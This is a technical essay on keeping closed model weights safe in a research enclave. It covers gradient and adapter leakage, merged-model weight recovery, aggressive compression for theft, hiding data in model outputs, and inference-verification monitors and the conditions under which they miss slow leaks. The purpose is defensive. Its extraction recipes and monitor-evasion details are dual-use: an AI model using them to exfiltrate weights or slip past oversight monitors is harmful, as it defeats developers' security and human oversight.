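The gradient with respect to a weight matrix has a simple structure. Suppose a layer computes y = Wx for one token, and let δ be the backward signal, ∂L/∂y, which measures how the loss changes with each output. Raising the weight in row i and column j changes output i by xⱼ, so

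∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ = δᵢxⱼ

The full gradient is the outer product δxᵀ, a table of every entry of δ multiplied by every entry of x. If x is (2, 1, 3) and δ is (0.5, −1), the table is

| | x₁ = 2 | x₂ = 1 | x₃ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ₁ = 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| δ₂ = −1 | −2 | −1 | −3 |

Every row of the weight gradient is a multiple of x, so the gradient reveals the layer's input activations. If the layer also adds a bias, the bias's gradient is δ, and dividing the first row by δ's first entry, 0.5, gives x exactly. Without a bias, the gradient reveals the direction of x but not its size.

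This structure also means that the large size of a gradient file gives little protection. For a square matrix in the example model, one token's gradient takes 537 MB, but x and δ together take only 66 KB. If the whole model consisted of such matrices, its 2 TB gradient for a one-token input would compress to about 240 MB. A team with an export limit of 1 GB a month could export four of these compressed gradients in that time.

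With enough gradients, a thief can work out weights from the way signals pass between layers. Consider a feed-forward layer with ReLU:

y = W₂ · max(0, W₁x)

The gradient for W₁ reveals x and the backward signal at the neurons, δ₁. The gradient for W₂ reveals the neurons' outputs and the backward signal at y, δ₂. For every neuron j that is on,

δ₁ⱼ = wⱼ · δ₂

where wⱼ is column j of W₂. This is one linear equation in 16,384 unknowns, so 16,384 varied tokens that switch the neuron on are enough to find the column. The same gradients supply the input and output of W₁, which the thief can recover by regression, as with exported activations. If the layers have no biases, the thief must also work out the scale of each token's signals.

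Charnock and colleagues' deepest level of access allows an even simpler theft, because it lets evaluators define the loss. Suppose a researcher sets the loss to half the sum of the squared weights:

L = ½ Σ w²

If the loss function is half the sum of the squared weights, the derivative with respect to each weight is the weight itself, so the gradient is a copy of the model. Ordinary training losses often include a small term of this kind to discourage large weights. An enclave that releases any part of a weight gradient therefore has to check the loss function as well as the file. The limit on exported data still applies, since this copy would be as large as any other.

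### Batches, clipping and noise

Researchers usually average gradients over a batch of many tokens, which hides the individual activations. For n tokens, the gradient is

(1/n) Σᵢ δᵢxᵢᵀ

Each row is now a mixture of all n inputs. The rank of the matrix cannot exceed n, so for small batches it usually reveals how many tokens went in, just as the rank of a set of logits reveals a model's width. The gradient also reveals which subspace the inputs lie in. But nine transcripts of 2,000 tokens each would generally fill all 16,384 dimensions of the example model, so an attacker would learn nothing from knowing the subspace.

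Most research on undoing this mixing concerns federated learning, in which organisations train a shared model by exchanging gradients instead of their private data. The attacker there knows the weights and wants the data. The equivalent attacker in an enclave is a developer who wants an evaluator's secret test questions.

*DAGER* (2024) describes how such an attacker can recover text. The attacker runs every token in the vocabulary through the model's first step and keeps those whose activations lie in the space revealed by the gradient. The attacker then uses the second layer's gradient to find which of these tokens follow one another. The method recovered batches of up to 128 texts almost perfectly from models including GPT-2 and LLaMa-2, and it also works on gradients from LoRA fine-tuning. *SOMP* (2026) uses differences between attention heads to help separate the texts in a batch.

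Larger batches can still protect data, but how much varies. Bouros and Liavas (2026), in *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints*, reconstructed photographs and scored the copies on a scale of visual difference where 0 means identical. In one test, the best score was 0.077 for batches of 16 and 0.577 for batches of 256. In another, with different photographs and a slightly different network, it was still 0.092 for batches of 128.

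A weight thief can get around batching more easily because they choose the data. A batch of 1,000 copies of the same one-token prompt has the same average gradient as a single copy. A minimum batch size therefore helps only if the enclave also requires varied examples within each batch and, as with averaged activations, refuses batches nearly identical to earlier ones.

Clipping shrinks any example's gradient that exceeds a set size but keeps its direction, so the activations are still in it. Developers normally combine clipping with random noise, which hides the weaker directions. Noise defeated *DAGER* almost completely, but *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) replaced *DAGER*'s yes-or-no test for each token with a gradual search for activations that fit. At a noise level of 0.001, this attack still scored over 70% on a measure of how many words it recovered.

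The amount of noise needed to prevent image reconstruction depends on the model. With batches of 32 photographs, Bouros and Liavas could still reconstruct some images from a small network when the noise was as strong as the gradient. With the larger VGG-16, they could do so even when the noise had about 32 times the gradient's power.

Clipping gradients and adding noise can together provide differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that no single training example affects the result very much. This protects an evaluator's data but not the weights, which affect every example's gradient. A thief could also average the noise away over repeated exports, as with noisy logits.

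Researchers seldom need to export a weight gradient. Fine-tuning uses each gradient once and then discards it. A researcher who wants to know which training examples pushed a model towards deception can compare the examples' gradients inside the enclave and export one similarity score for each.

### What an adapter contains

An adapter's shape reveals the model's width, and its labels may reveal the number of layers and the names of the matrices in each. Its values depend on the weights less directly. Training usually starts with B at zero and A at random values, and the gradients for one token are

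∂L/∂B = δ(Ax)ᵀ

∂L/∂A = Bᵀδxᵀ

Each update therefore adds a multiple of the backward signal δ to the columns of B and a multiple of the activations x to the rows of A. After one step on one token, the direction of δ can be read from B. After thousands of steps on varied text, a rank-8 adapter holds only eight mixtures of backward signals and eight mixtures of activations for each weight matrix it adapts. A dishonest researcher could export many adapters, each trained for a single step, so the enclave should require a minimum amount of varied training data, as it would for probes.

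An adapter's size limits how much it can reveal about the model's weights. An adapter for one square matrix W takes up 524 KB, so it can hold at most 0.2% of the matrix's information. An honestly trained adapter probably holds far less, because training doesn't reward it for recording W.

However, someone can deliberately put the most important part of W in an adapter. *LoREnc* (Ahn, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) does this to protect models stored on phones. It splits each weight matrix into a few dominant components, which go into the adapter, and a remainder, which stays on the phone. With only four components missing from each matrix, GPT-2 answered a prompt by repeating the letter "a", but it worked as before once the adapter was restored. A thief who exported such an adapter would still lack nearly all the weights, but an enclave should compare every adapter with the base model's dominant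 components before releasing it.

Adapters can also reveal the data behind them. The developer has the base model, so it can run an evaluator's adapter and see how the training changed the model's behavior. Someone without the base model cannot do this, but if the closed model is a modified version of a public one, the adapter might partly work on the public version.

### Merged models

Developers often add an adapter into the base weights to get a single merged matrix:

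W′ = W + BA

Exporting the merged matrix W′ reveals far more than exporting the adapter matrices B and A, even though the fine-tuned model behaves the same either way. The adapter is a small correction to W and is useless without it. W′ already includes both W and the correction, so someone who exports all the merged matrices has stolen a working model. If they also have the adapter, they can subtract BA from W′ to get the original weights exactly.

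Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, showed that several merged models are enough to recover the base even without the adapters. They were concerned about developers that publish safety-trained models and keep the unsafe original private. Their method works on one matrix at a time:

1. Average the merged matrices to get a first guess at W.
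2. Subtract the guess from each merged matrix, and keep only the strongest r components of what remains, where r is the adapters' rank. This gives an estimate of each BA.
3. Subtract each estimate from its merged matrix, and average the results to get a better guess at W.
4. Repeat until the guess stops changing.

This works because all the models share the same W, while each adapter's contribution is different and low-rank. The attacker does not need to know the rank in advance, because subtracting one merged matrix from another cancels W and leaves a matrix whose rank is at most the sum of the two adapters' ranks.

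Researchers recovered the original weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion from five versions made by merging in adapters from a public marketplace. For the language model Mistral-7B, they needed 12 versions after one kind of fine-tuning and 8 after another. With the 12 versions, the typical error in a weight was about 6 billionths, compared with about 22 millionths from simple averaging. The calculation took under five minutes on a cluster of desktop graphics cards.

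Horwitz and colleagues did not test models whose weights had all changed freely in fine-tuning, and that kind of fine-tuning is probably much harder to undo. They knew of no defence in 2024. Ahn and colleagues later offered one. Removing the dominant components from the published weights also stops Horwitz's method from recovering the base model's true weights. They claim only that this resists known attacks and give no cryptographic guarantee.

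An easier defence is to refuse to export merged weights at all. A single merged matrix from the example model is only 268 MB, so three would fit within a monthly limit of 1 GB, and a reviewer might mistake them for the product of a researcher's own training. If a researcher has fine-tuned all the weights, the enclave should subtract W from the result before considering any part of it for release.

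### Fine-tuned models with a public base

The risk is different when the base model is public and only the developer's additions are secret. Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues (2021), in *Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models*, attacked text classifiers made from BERT, a public language model, and one private layer. They could run BERT on a set of texts to compute the activations entering the private layer. They then queried the classifier for its probabilities on the same texts and solved linear equations for the layer's weights.

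When the developer had trained only the new layer, the attack used 769 queries to copy a classifier that labels reviews as positive or negative, and the copy agreed with the original on every test input. That is one query more than the 768 activations BERT produces. Ordinary sentences worked as queries, so the attack looked like normal use.

When the developer had also fine-tuned BERT, the attacker no longer knew the exact activations, and agreement fell to 83%. On a harder task with three possible labels, agreement fell to 44%, not much better than guessing. The researchers did better by first training a copy of the whole classifier on the original's answers and then solving for the last layer, but the second step added at most about four percentage points.

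The equations in this work recovered one layer on top of a public model, so Charnock and colleagues overstate the result when they cite it as evidence that evaluators with deep access could recover a model's weights. The result matters more for safeguards, such as a linear probe that a developer might use on its model's activations to detect dangerous requests. If an enclave let a researcher export those activations along with the probe's exact scores, the researcher could work out the probe from 16,385 varied examples and then look for requests it misses. Releasing only whether the probe flagged each request would make this harder.

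### A file no reviewer can read

An adapter is also a large file of numbers that a human can't interpret. The example adapter is 105 MB, as much as 13,000 transcripts, and a dishonest researcher could fill it with transcripts, other secrets or 0.01% of the model's weights. Testing whether the adapter works would catch someone who replaced all its contents, but not someone who replaced only part of them. They could hide 26 MB of data in the last 4 of each value's 16 bits, probably with little effect on the model's behaviour.

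Some of the space in an adapter has no effect on the model at all. For any invertible matrix M with eight rows and columns,

BA = (BM)(M⁻¹A)

A researcher can therefore choose the 64 numbers in M freely for each of the 200 adapted matrices and change the file without changing what it does. The researcher could hide about 26 KB of data this way, more than enough to describe the model's architecture. The enclave can prevent this by multiplying B and A together and splitting the product again in a standard way.

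Capping rank and precision reduces the rest. Going from rank 8 to rank 1, and from 16 bits per value to 4, shrinks the example adapter from 105 MB to 3.3 MB. But some fine-tuning needs a higher rank. The marketplace adapters that Horwitz and colleagues used in one test had ranks from 8 to 100, and at rank 100 and 16 bits per value the example adapter would be 1.3 GB.

As a stronger measure, the enclave's staff can retrain the adapter from the researcher's instructions, using their own random starting values, and export that copy instead. Anything the researcher hid in the original file would be lost. The researcher could still try to hide information in the training data or code, but that information would have to survive retraining.

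### Alternatives to exporting an adapter

Evaluators fine-tune closed models mainly to test for hidden or suppressed abilities. Charnock and colleagues say this gives a more reliable upper limit on a model's dangerous abilities. This testing doesn't require exporting an adapter, and researchers have several other ways to share their work.

| Option | What leaves | Research it allows | Main drawback |
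|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the adapter inside | Scores before and after fine-tuning | Measuring hidden abilities, testing whether safeguards survive fine-tuning | Others need enclave access to check the adapter |
| Export the training recipe | Code, settings and sometimes data | Repeating the experiment in the enclave or on another model | A recipe for removing safeguards may be dangerous |
| Export a capped adapter | About 3 MB at rank 1 and 4 bits | Studying how fine-tuning changes weights | May work less well, and can still carry hidden data |
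| Retrain on an open-weight model | Nothing from the closed model | Publishing and examining every weight | May not show how the closed model behaves |

The adapter should stay inside the enclave by default. Researchers can still measure its properties there, such as how strongly it changes each layer or how closely it resembles another adapter.

Exporting the recipe for training an adapter often releases little new information, because researchers usually bring in the training data and code themselves. The only addition may be a few settings they found by experiment, such as the number of training steps. If the closed model wrote some of the training data, that data should count as transcripts. Repeating a recipe gives a slightly different adapter each time, so researchers should report scores from several runs.

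Retraining on an open-weight model works well for research on methods. A team that has invented a way to detect hidden abilities could run the same recipe on the closed model and an open one, publish the open model's adapter in full, and report only scores for the closed one. If the scores are similar, other researchers can study the open version in detail with some confidence that it resembles the closed one. If they differ, further work has to happen inside the enclave.

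The strongest reason to export an adapter is to let another group test it on the same model in a different enclave. The first enclave can check the second's attestation, then encrypt the adapter so that only the second can open it. The adapter then never reaches a researcher's own computer, and both enclaves can apply the same export rules to anything the researchers learn from it.

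## Whether compression and hidden encoding defeat a data limit

A limit of 1 GB a month protects the example model for 83 years only if a thief exports every weight at full size. A thief would probably compress the weights and accept a slightly worse model. The thief would also have to hide the weights in exports that look like research, because a reviewer would stop a file of plain weights. In the formula T = S / (uR), compression reduces S. Hiding the weights raises u, the share of the allowance that a thief can use without getting caught, but it cannot get more data out than the limit allows.

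### How small the weights can get

Developers compress models by storing each weight in fewer bits, but they need the compressed model to run quickly. A thief can compress the weights much more because they can spend weeks unpacking and repairing them after the theft.

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* measures how much stronger the compression can be. The researchers cut each layer's weights into small groups and replaced each group with the closest entry in a shared list of typical groups. They then compressed the remaining errors in the same way, up to four times. After unpacking the weights, they briefly trained the model to restore its abilities. The table gives scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns 25%.

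| Bits per weight | Qwen2-1.5B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 16 (original) | 56.5% | 70.5% |
| 3.01 | | 65.5% |
| 2.26 | | 61.2% |
| 2.03 | 55.5% | |
| 1.5 | | 48.5% |
| 1.15 | 54.9% | |
| 0.58 | 48.4% | |

The smaller model lost only 1.6 percentage points at 1.15 bits per weight, about a fourteenth of its original size. Its repair training used 1 billion tokens, roughly 0.01% of the tokens its developer used to train it. The same training on random weights gave a score of 25.6%, so the model's abilities came from the compressed weights. The larger model lost 22 points at 1.5 bits, but it received only 50 million tokens of repair training, so the two columns aren't a fair comparison of model sizes.

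The study's claim of up to 100-fold compression has much weaker support. The researchers compressed Llama-3-70B 160-fold, to 0.1 bits per weight, with little error in the weights, but did not test whether the compressed model still worked.

*Hardware-Native Joint Sparse-Quantization for Trillion-Scale Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports that a compressed version of Kimi-K2.5, which has a trillion parameters, as many as the example model, kept about 96% of its performance on general benchmarks. Multi-step reasoning suffered more. Compression errors often sent the model into loops that used up its whole token allowance. A thief who wants a frontier model for long programming tasks might therefore have to settle for milder compression or pay for a lot of training to repair the damage.

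### The sums again

The example model already stores each weight in one byte, so tenfold compression would leave 0.8 bits per weight. That lies between two levels tested on the smaller Qwen model, which caused losses of 1.6 and 8.1 points. Tenfold is a sensible figure for planning, though nobody has shown that a frontier model would still perform well after it. The last column uses 0.1 bits per weight, which remains speculative.

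| | 8 bits per weight (1 TB) | 0.8 bits (100 GB) | 0.1 bits (12.5 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One team at 1 GB a month | 83 years | 8.3 years | 12.5 months |
| 20 colluding teams at 1 GB a month each | 4.2 years | 5 months | 19 days |
| Share of the weights that fits in a 50 GB lifetime limit | 5% | 50% | All of them, four times over |

A single team would still need longer than most models stay valuable. Twenty colluding teams would not, and five months is also a short time in which to catch them. *Aggressive Compression* estimates a thief's chance of escaping detection as

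P = (1 − p)ᵀ

where p is the chance of detection each day and T is the number of days the theft takes. It assumes p is 0.1%. On that assumption, a team that needed 8.3 years would escape about 5% of the time, and a theft that took five months would succeed about 86% of the time.

A developer should therefore set the lifetime limit according to the compressed size of the weights. Keeping the limit at 5% of 100 GB would allow 5 GB over two years. Split among 20 teams, that is about 10 MB per team per month, enough for only 100 charts of 100 KB each.

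### Making stolen weights less useful

The researchers also tried three defences that alter the weights. They fine-tuned a small model to make the rows of its weight matrices less alike and therefore harder to compress. The compressed weights grew by only 3 to 10%, so 8.3 years would become nine at most.

Another defence regularly rotates the weights without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together. Like Greenblatt's suggestion of shuffling the neurons, it fails if the thief first puts the weights into a standard form. The researchers recovered one layer's usefulness this way with only tens of training steps, although relearning a whole model seemed much harder.

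They preferred a forensic watermark, a pattern of tiny changes to the weights that records when and where a copy was in use. Adding it to one layer took 0.1 seconds, and it survived fine-tuning on 1.2 million tokens. They did not test whether someone could deliberately remove it. A watermark doesn't prevent theft, but an enclave could give each team a differently marked copy, which might deter researchers who work under their real names.

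An enclave has one advantage over the commercial servers in the study. A thief has to compress the weights before exporting them, and sorting a trillion weights into groups takes computing time that a researcher would struggle to explain as part of an ordinary project.

### Compressing the research instead

Defenders can use compression too. If legitimate exports take up less space, the developer can lower the limit without restricting research. Rinberg and colleagues tested several ways to compress text for this purpose.

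Their lossless method reproduces the text exactly. As in Greenblatt's proposal, it relies on identical copies of a small language model at each end. A token to which the model gave probability p costs about

−log₂ p

bits to send. A token with a probability of 50% costs one bit, and one with a probability of one in a thousand costs about ten.

With Mistral-7B as the shared model, chatbot conversations shrank to 0.18 of the size they would have under a simple encoding that uses the same number of bits for every token. The common compression program gzip reduced them to 0.77. Fine-tuning an adapter for each of ten topics halved the model's ratio to 0.09. When a program chose the adapter from the prompt alone, the ratio was 0.10, and even a wrongly chosen adapter averaged 0.13. The ratio improved most for computer code, from 0.28 to 0.10.

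Asking the model to rewrite its answer as briefly as possible saved more. On competition maths problems, this gave a ratio of 0.039, or 0.034 when the researchers generated ten rewrites and kept the most compressible, compared with 0.063 for the most compressible of ten ordinary answers. The rewrites were about a quarter as long, but each character was harder to predict because the stock phrases were gone.

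The question method is the most extreme, since only ten yes-or-no answers have to leave the enclave. Its success varied widely. The table shows how many problems Haiku corrected, out of those it had got wrong and Opus had got right.

| Test | Haiku answers its own questions | Opus answers them | Opus also writes them |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems | 19.1% | 23.3% | 27.6% |
| Geometry | 28.1% | 37.3% | 37.3% |
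| Competition maths | 10.8% | 6.9% | 9.8% |
| Short Python programs | 36.4% | 37.9% | 51.5% |

Across the eight tests, the rate with Opus answering was 23 to 72% on the easier ones and 7 to 38% on the harder ones. Haiku sometimes failed because it checked every step of a wrong approach but never asked whether the approach was right. On programming problems, it asked about side issues, such as whether to add type labels, and missed the bug. Asking 100 questions instead of ten brought small, inconsistent gains.

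Only the lossless method is generally suitable for research data. A safety researcher who exports a transcript needs the model's exact words, because a rewrite might remove the hesitation or odd phrase that made the transcript worth exporting. The question method helps a small model write its own answer instead of transmitting the large model's, which is useful to a customer but worthless as evidence about the large model.

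At a ratio of 0.09, a 2,000-token transcript would take up about 400 bytes instead of 8 KB, and 5,000 transcripts would take up 2 MB. The sender's and receiver's models must compute exactly the same predictions, or the text comes out garbled. Compressed transcripts are as useful for distillation as uncompressed ones, so the enclave has to count transcripts as well as bytes.

Language models can't do much to compress activations, which are long lists of irregular numbers. A chart of 200 values, however, takes only 400 bytes if the enclave exports the values and the researcher draws the chart outside. Exporting 200 such charts, or 80 KB, on each of 22 working days would use about 1.8 MB a month, well within the 10 MB limit. The enclave should compress the files, after any review, because a person can't read a compressed file and a researcher's own compressor could add data to it.

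### Data in ordinary-looking outputs

Most research exports have room for hidden data. A writer can phrase a sentence in many ways without changing its meaning, and readers rarely check the final digits in a table of measurements. A malicious program could choose the wording or the digits to encode a message that only its recipient can read, a practice called steganography.

*Your Model Is Leaking* (2026) reports that approved recordings of activations can also carry hidden data, which the tested defences did not reliably detect or remove.

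Inspecting the output will not solve the problem by itself. A program can flag text that reads strangely, but a careful thief would keep the wording natural. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) cite a proof that, if standard cryptography works, someone could in principle design a hidden code for any given practical test that would set it off hardly more often than honest text does.

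### Recomputing the model's answers

Their alternative is to recompute the answers. A language model picks its tokens at random, but the randomness comes from a starting number called a seed. A separate, trusted server with the same model, prompt and seed should therefore pick almost the same tokens. If the original server replaced some tokens to carry a message, its output will differ from the trusted server's.

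Two runs of the same model on the same prompt can differ slightly even when everyone is honest. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in another order can change the last digits, and the order depends on how many requests the chips process together. If two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one the model chooses. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) found that over 98% of tokens still matched. Where they did not, there were usually only two or three plausible alternatives.

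The verifier accepts any token that such rounding errors could explain, and the number of acceptable tokens limits how much a thief can hide. If A is the set of acceptable tokens at some position, that position can carry at most

log₂ |A|

bits. One acceptable token carries nothing, and two carry one bit. If 2% of positions allowed two tokens and the rest allowed one, the text could hide 0.02 bits per token on average. An unchecked token could carry about 17.

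In tests on the public model Qwen3-30B-A3B, the verifier cut the hidden capacity to less than 0.5% of the maximum. A theft that would otherwise take one day would take more than 200. The false-alarm rate is less clear because the paper gives it as 1% in one place and 0.01% in another. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) puts the remaining capacity at about 0.1 bits per token.

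Checking a text takes less compute than generating it, because the verifier can process the finished text in one pass instead of token by token. The verifier can also check only a random sample. If 1% of messages hide something, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one that does. An enclave with a strict data limit exports so little text that it could check all of it.

The 200-fold figure comes from ordinary chatbot prompts. *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification* (Kezins, 2026) found that the slowdown falls to between 60- and 118-fold when the attacker chooses the prompts. Researchers in an enclave choose their own prompts, so developers should plan for a 60-fold slowdown. At that rate, a gigabyte of text, or about 250 million tokens, could hide about 9 MB.

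An enclave may be able to close this gap because its operator controls the hardware. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) repeated runs on the same type of chip with the same software, number format and batch size. The results were identical to the last bit, except for some compressed models whose software added numbers in an unpredictable order. Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces several NVIDIA chips' rounding on an ordinary processor. If the enclave records the batch size for every step, the verifier can accept exactly one token at each position, so the check becomes pass or fail.

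The same method could check exported activations, since the verifier can recompute them from the prompt. It works less well for a researcher's own analysis, because if an approved program hides weights in its results, rerunning it reproduces the same results, including the hidden weights. Recomputation can confirm which program produced a file, but someone still has to decide whether that program hides weights in its output.

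The method also works only if nobody tampers with the verifier or its records and the attacker does not choose the random seeds. Even with perfect checking, a researcher can convey a little information by choosing which genuine answers to export. Having the enclave pick transcripts at random, as a defence against distillation, would also help with this.

### Leaks too slow to notice

A verifier that tolerates small differences needs a rule for when they add up to an alarm. Honest traffic will eventually trigger an alarm set to go off at the first suspicious token, but if the alarm requires overwhelming evidence, someone who steals data slowly can stay below the threshold.

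Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, designed a test that accumulates evidence while limiting false alarms. It begins with a score of 1 and multiplies it after every response by

1 + λ(A − q)

Here A is 1 if the response contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 if it doesn't, q is an upper estimate of how often honest responses contain one, and λ sets how strongly the score reacts. Suppose q is 0.1 and λ is 2. A suspicious response multiplies the score by 2.8, and a clean one multiplies it by 0.8. When one response in ten is suspicious, the average multiplier is 1, so honest traffic doesn't push the score up on average. When half are suspicious, the score passes 200 after about 14 responses.

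The alarm sounds when the score reaches 200. By Ville's inequality, honest traffic has at most a 1 in 200 chance of reaching that score, however long the monitoring lasts. Allowing another 1 in 200 for errors in estimating q gives a total false-alarm limit of 1%. The real test combines seven such scores, each with a different definition of a suspicious mismatch.

The researchers tested four public models, drawing 1,000 sequences of 250 responses for each setting. When the attacker didn't know the seed, the test caught every sequence, typically within 6 to 14 responses, and raised no false alarms. An attacker who knew the seed could confine the hidden data to near-ties, where honest mismatches also occur. The table shows how often the test caught this attacker at the highest leak rate tried on each model.

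| Model | Hidden bits per token | Sequences caught |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.036 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.047 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.046 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.030 | 0% |

At the lowest leak rate tried on each model, between 0.007 and 0.01 bits per token, the test caught 5.6% of sequences on Qwen3-32B and none on the other three models. On two models, the test failed even at the highest rate. Both use a mixture of experts, and honest runs of them produced three to four times as many mismatches as honest runs of the other two. Four models are too few to show that the mixture-of-experts design caused the failures.

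For comparison, the researchers applied the 2025 paper's rule for classifying tokens and raised an alarm at the first token classified as dangerous. The rule missed every attack by someone without the seed and raised false alarms on at least 98% of honest sequences. This is a harsh version of the rule, because Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues had not specified how to combine evidence from many tokens.

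The 1% guarantee holds only if the prompts resemble those used to estimate q. Researchers in an enclave often write strange prompts on purpose, so the operator would have to recalibrate the test for each project or accept more false alarms.

### Small secrets

The undetected leak on Qwen3-30B-A3B was about 2,100 bits over 250 responses. At that rate, a thief would need about 27 trillion tokens to export the example model's compressed weights. Exporting a 256-bit encryption key would take about 8,400 tokens, or just over four transcripts. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that rates this low may sufficiently slow the theft of whole models but do not protect small secrets.

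The next table compares how much one team could export with an allowance of 1 GB a month. The middle column assumes the team can fill its whole allowance with stolen data. The last column assumes it can export only verified text, with 9 MB of data hidden in that text each month.

| Target | Whole allowance | Hidden in verified text |
|---|---|---|
| All weights, compressed to 100 GB | 8.3 years | About 930 years |
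| Adapter of 105 MB | 3 days | 1 year |
| Capped adapter of 3.3 MB | 2 hours | 11 days |
| Description of the architecture, 4 KB | 10 seconds | 19 minutes |
| Encryption key, 32 bytes | Under a second | 9 seconds |

Data limits therefore protect whole weights well, especially when the enclave also verifies its text. Even 20 colluding teams would need about 46 years to hide the compressed weights in verified transcripts. But if a closed model differs from a public one only by an adapter, the same limit protects it for only a few days.

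Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues point out that a thief who has copied a developer's encrypted backups of the weights needs only the small key that unlocks them. The enclave's limit doesn't apply to the backups, because they are stored elsewhere. Lowering the limit would not help, since a limit low enough to block a key would also block every useful export. The enclave should instead delete its decryption keys after loading the weights and before any researcher's code runs, and the developer should never reuse those keys for backups.

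Design secrets are harder to remove because researchers need some of them to do their work. Someone who captures activations at a chosen layer has to know which layers exist. An interface can hide the serving code and training details, but a researcher who learns how many layers the model has can remember the number.

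## What reviewers can and cannot catch before release

An encryption key or a description of the architecture fits under any practical data limit, so someone also has to examine each file before it leaves. Services that let researchers analyse confidential health, tax and census records have done this for more than twenty years. Much of their procedure also applies to a model enclave, although the enclave protects facts about a model rather than about people. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic procedure, in which an output that passes review leaves with its audit log and one that fails goes back to the researcher for revision.

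### The review step by step

Adapted to a model enclave, the review could work as follows.

1. The researcher lists the files, the question each one answers, the program and inputs that produced it, and who will receive it. At the UK's Office for National Statistics, officers check that outputs fit the project's aims as well as protecting confidentiality, according to ADR UK's *New process at the ONS aims to speed up output clearance*.
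2. The airlock copies the files to storage that the researcher cannot change. It computes a fingerprint of each file, a short code that would change if anything in the file did.
3. Software checks each file's type, size, numerical precision and format, then rewrites it in a plain version.
4. Software compares the request with everything that this team and others have already exported.
5. Two people review the files separately. OpenSAFELY, a platform for analysing health records, works this way, as the Bennett Institute's *The OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service* (2023) explains.
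6. The reviewers release each file, ask for changes, or refuse it and give a reason.
7. The airlock sends the approved file to the named recipient, logs the decision and adds the export to a running total. The platform described in *E-Research Institutional Cloud Architecture (ERICA)* also keeps a copy of every file that enters or leaves.

The automatic checks in step 3 cover data that a reader would never see. A chart copied from a spreadsheet, for example, can contain the whole table it was drawn from. HBS (2026), a health data service in Northern Ireland, therefore accepts graphs only as flat files with no embedded data. Where possible, it wants researchers to export the counts and draw the graph outside.

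Limiting the precision of exported numbers also reduces the room for hidden data. A computer usually stores an accuracy score in 64 bits, but a score out of 1,000 needs only about 10. For a table of 40 such scores, rounding to a tenth of a percentage point loses no information and cuts the room for hidden data from 2,560 bits to about 400. That is still enough for a 256-bit encryption key, so a reviewer should also read the program that computed the scores.

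### Fixed rules and judgement

Some data services rely on fixed rules. The Czech national health information system suppresses, combines or alters any result based on fewer than 10 observations, according to *Implementation of a National Synthetic Data Infrastructure for Privacy-Preserving Analytical Workflows*. Software can apply such a rule instantly and consistently, but the rule will block some harmless results and pass some harmful ones.

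British data services mostly combine rules with judgement. Simple, cautious rules clear most outputs, and staff spend their time on the exceptions. Alves and Ritchie (2020) argue in *Runners, repeaters, strangers and aliens* that this approach serves both researchers and data services better than the alternatives.

A British project called SACRO built software for the routine part of checking. Smith, Albashir and colleagues explain in *Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs (SACRO)* that it groups outputs that carry the same risks. A pie chart gets the same checks as a table of counts because it contains the same information. The software marks suspicious cells for staff to inspect, and researchers can request an exception and explain why they need it.

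Sorting exports by class would suit a model enclave well. The enclave could clear rounded scores automatically and send anything containing long lists of numbers to a specialist. An image with 16,384 pixels, each shaded according to one activation, should follow the same rules as an activation file because it contains the same kind of data.

### Workload, delay and error

The Bennett Institute's *Running the OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service* (2023) contains the best published workload figures. OpenSAFELY received 447 requests between July 2021 and October 2022, with a median of five files each. Reviewers answered 91% within seven days. In a sample of 75 reviews, about 55% took under 10 minutes and about 95% took under 30.

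Researchers elsewhere wait longer. The Office for National Statistics has asked them to allow at least 10 working days (*Service updates*), and HBS may take up to 20 for most final outputs. Computing the results can take far less time. *Five safes task execution service* describes a demonstration in which two simple analyses took between 21 and 51 seconds, and manual review remained the main cause of delay.

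A model enclave with 20 teams, each making two requests a month, would have 40 requests a month, about as many as OpenSAFELY had in late 2022. If two reviewers each spent half an hour on every request, reviewing them would take 40 hours a month. Transcripts would take much longer. Two hundred transcripts of 2,000 tokens contain about 300,000 words, which would take one person 20 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Reading a random 20 would take two hours, but if only one of the 200 were bad, the sample would have only a 10% chance of including it.

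Error rates are harder to find. SACRO's *Consensus Statement on the use of Automation when Checking the Disclosure Risk* (2023) asks data services to monitor the error rates of people and software, but gives none. A Scottish service that tried SACRO's software on past projects reported that the software was as accurate as a human checker, but it gave no figures either.

It is also uncertain how much a second reviewer helps. Patient Safety Solutions describes a 2019 review of double-checking, which nurses and pharmacists use to prevent medication errors. Of three good-quality studies in the review, one linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and one measured only whether staff carried out the checks. If two reviewers each miss one problem in ten and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one in a hundred, but a second reviewer doesn't help with problems the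 human eye can't see.

### Files that nobody can read

Reviewers who check statistics can often see a problem directly. Ritchie, Tilbrook and colleagues, in *Machine learning models in trusted research environments*, give the example of a table showing that a single female accountant in Cornwall had died of a new Covid variant. Reviewers can't spot a problem this way in a list of 16,384 decimals, which might be a probe, a set of activations, or an encrypted description of the architecture scaled to look like either.

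Data services faced this problem when researchers began asking to export machine-learning models trained on patients' records. Such a model may have millions of parameters in a file that people cannot read. Some types store original patient records among their parameters. *Machine Learning Models Disclosure from Trusted Research Environments (TRE), Challenges and Opportunities* (2021) warned that a model may be unsafe even if a checker sees nothing wrong with it.

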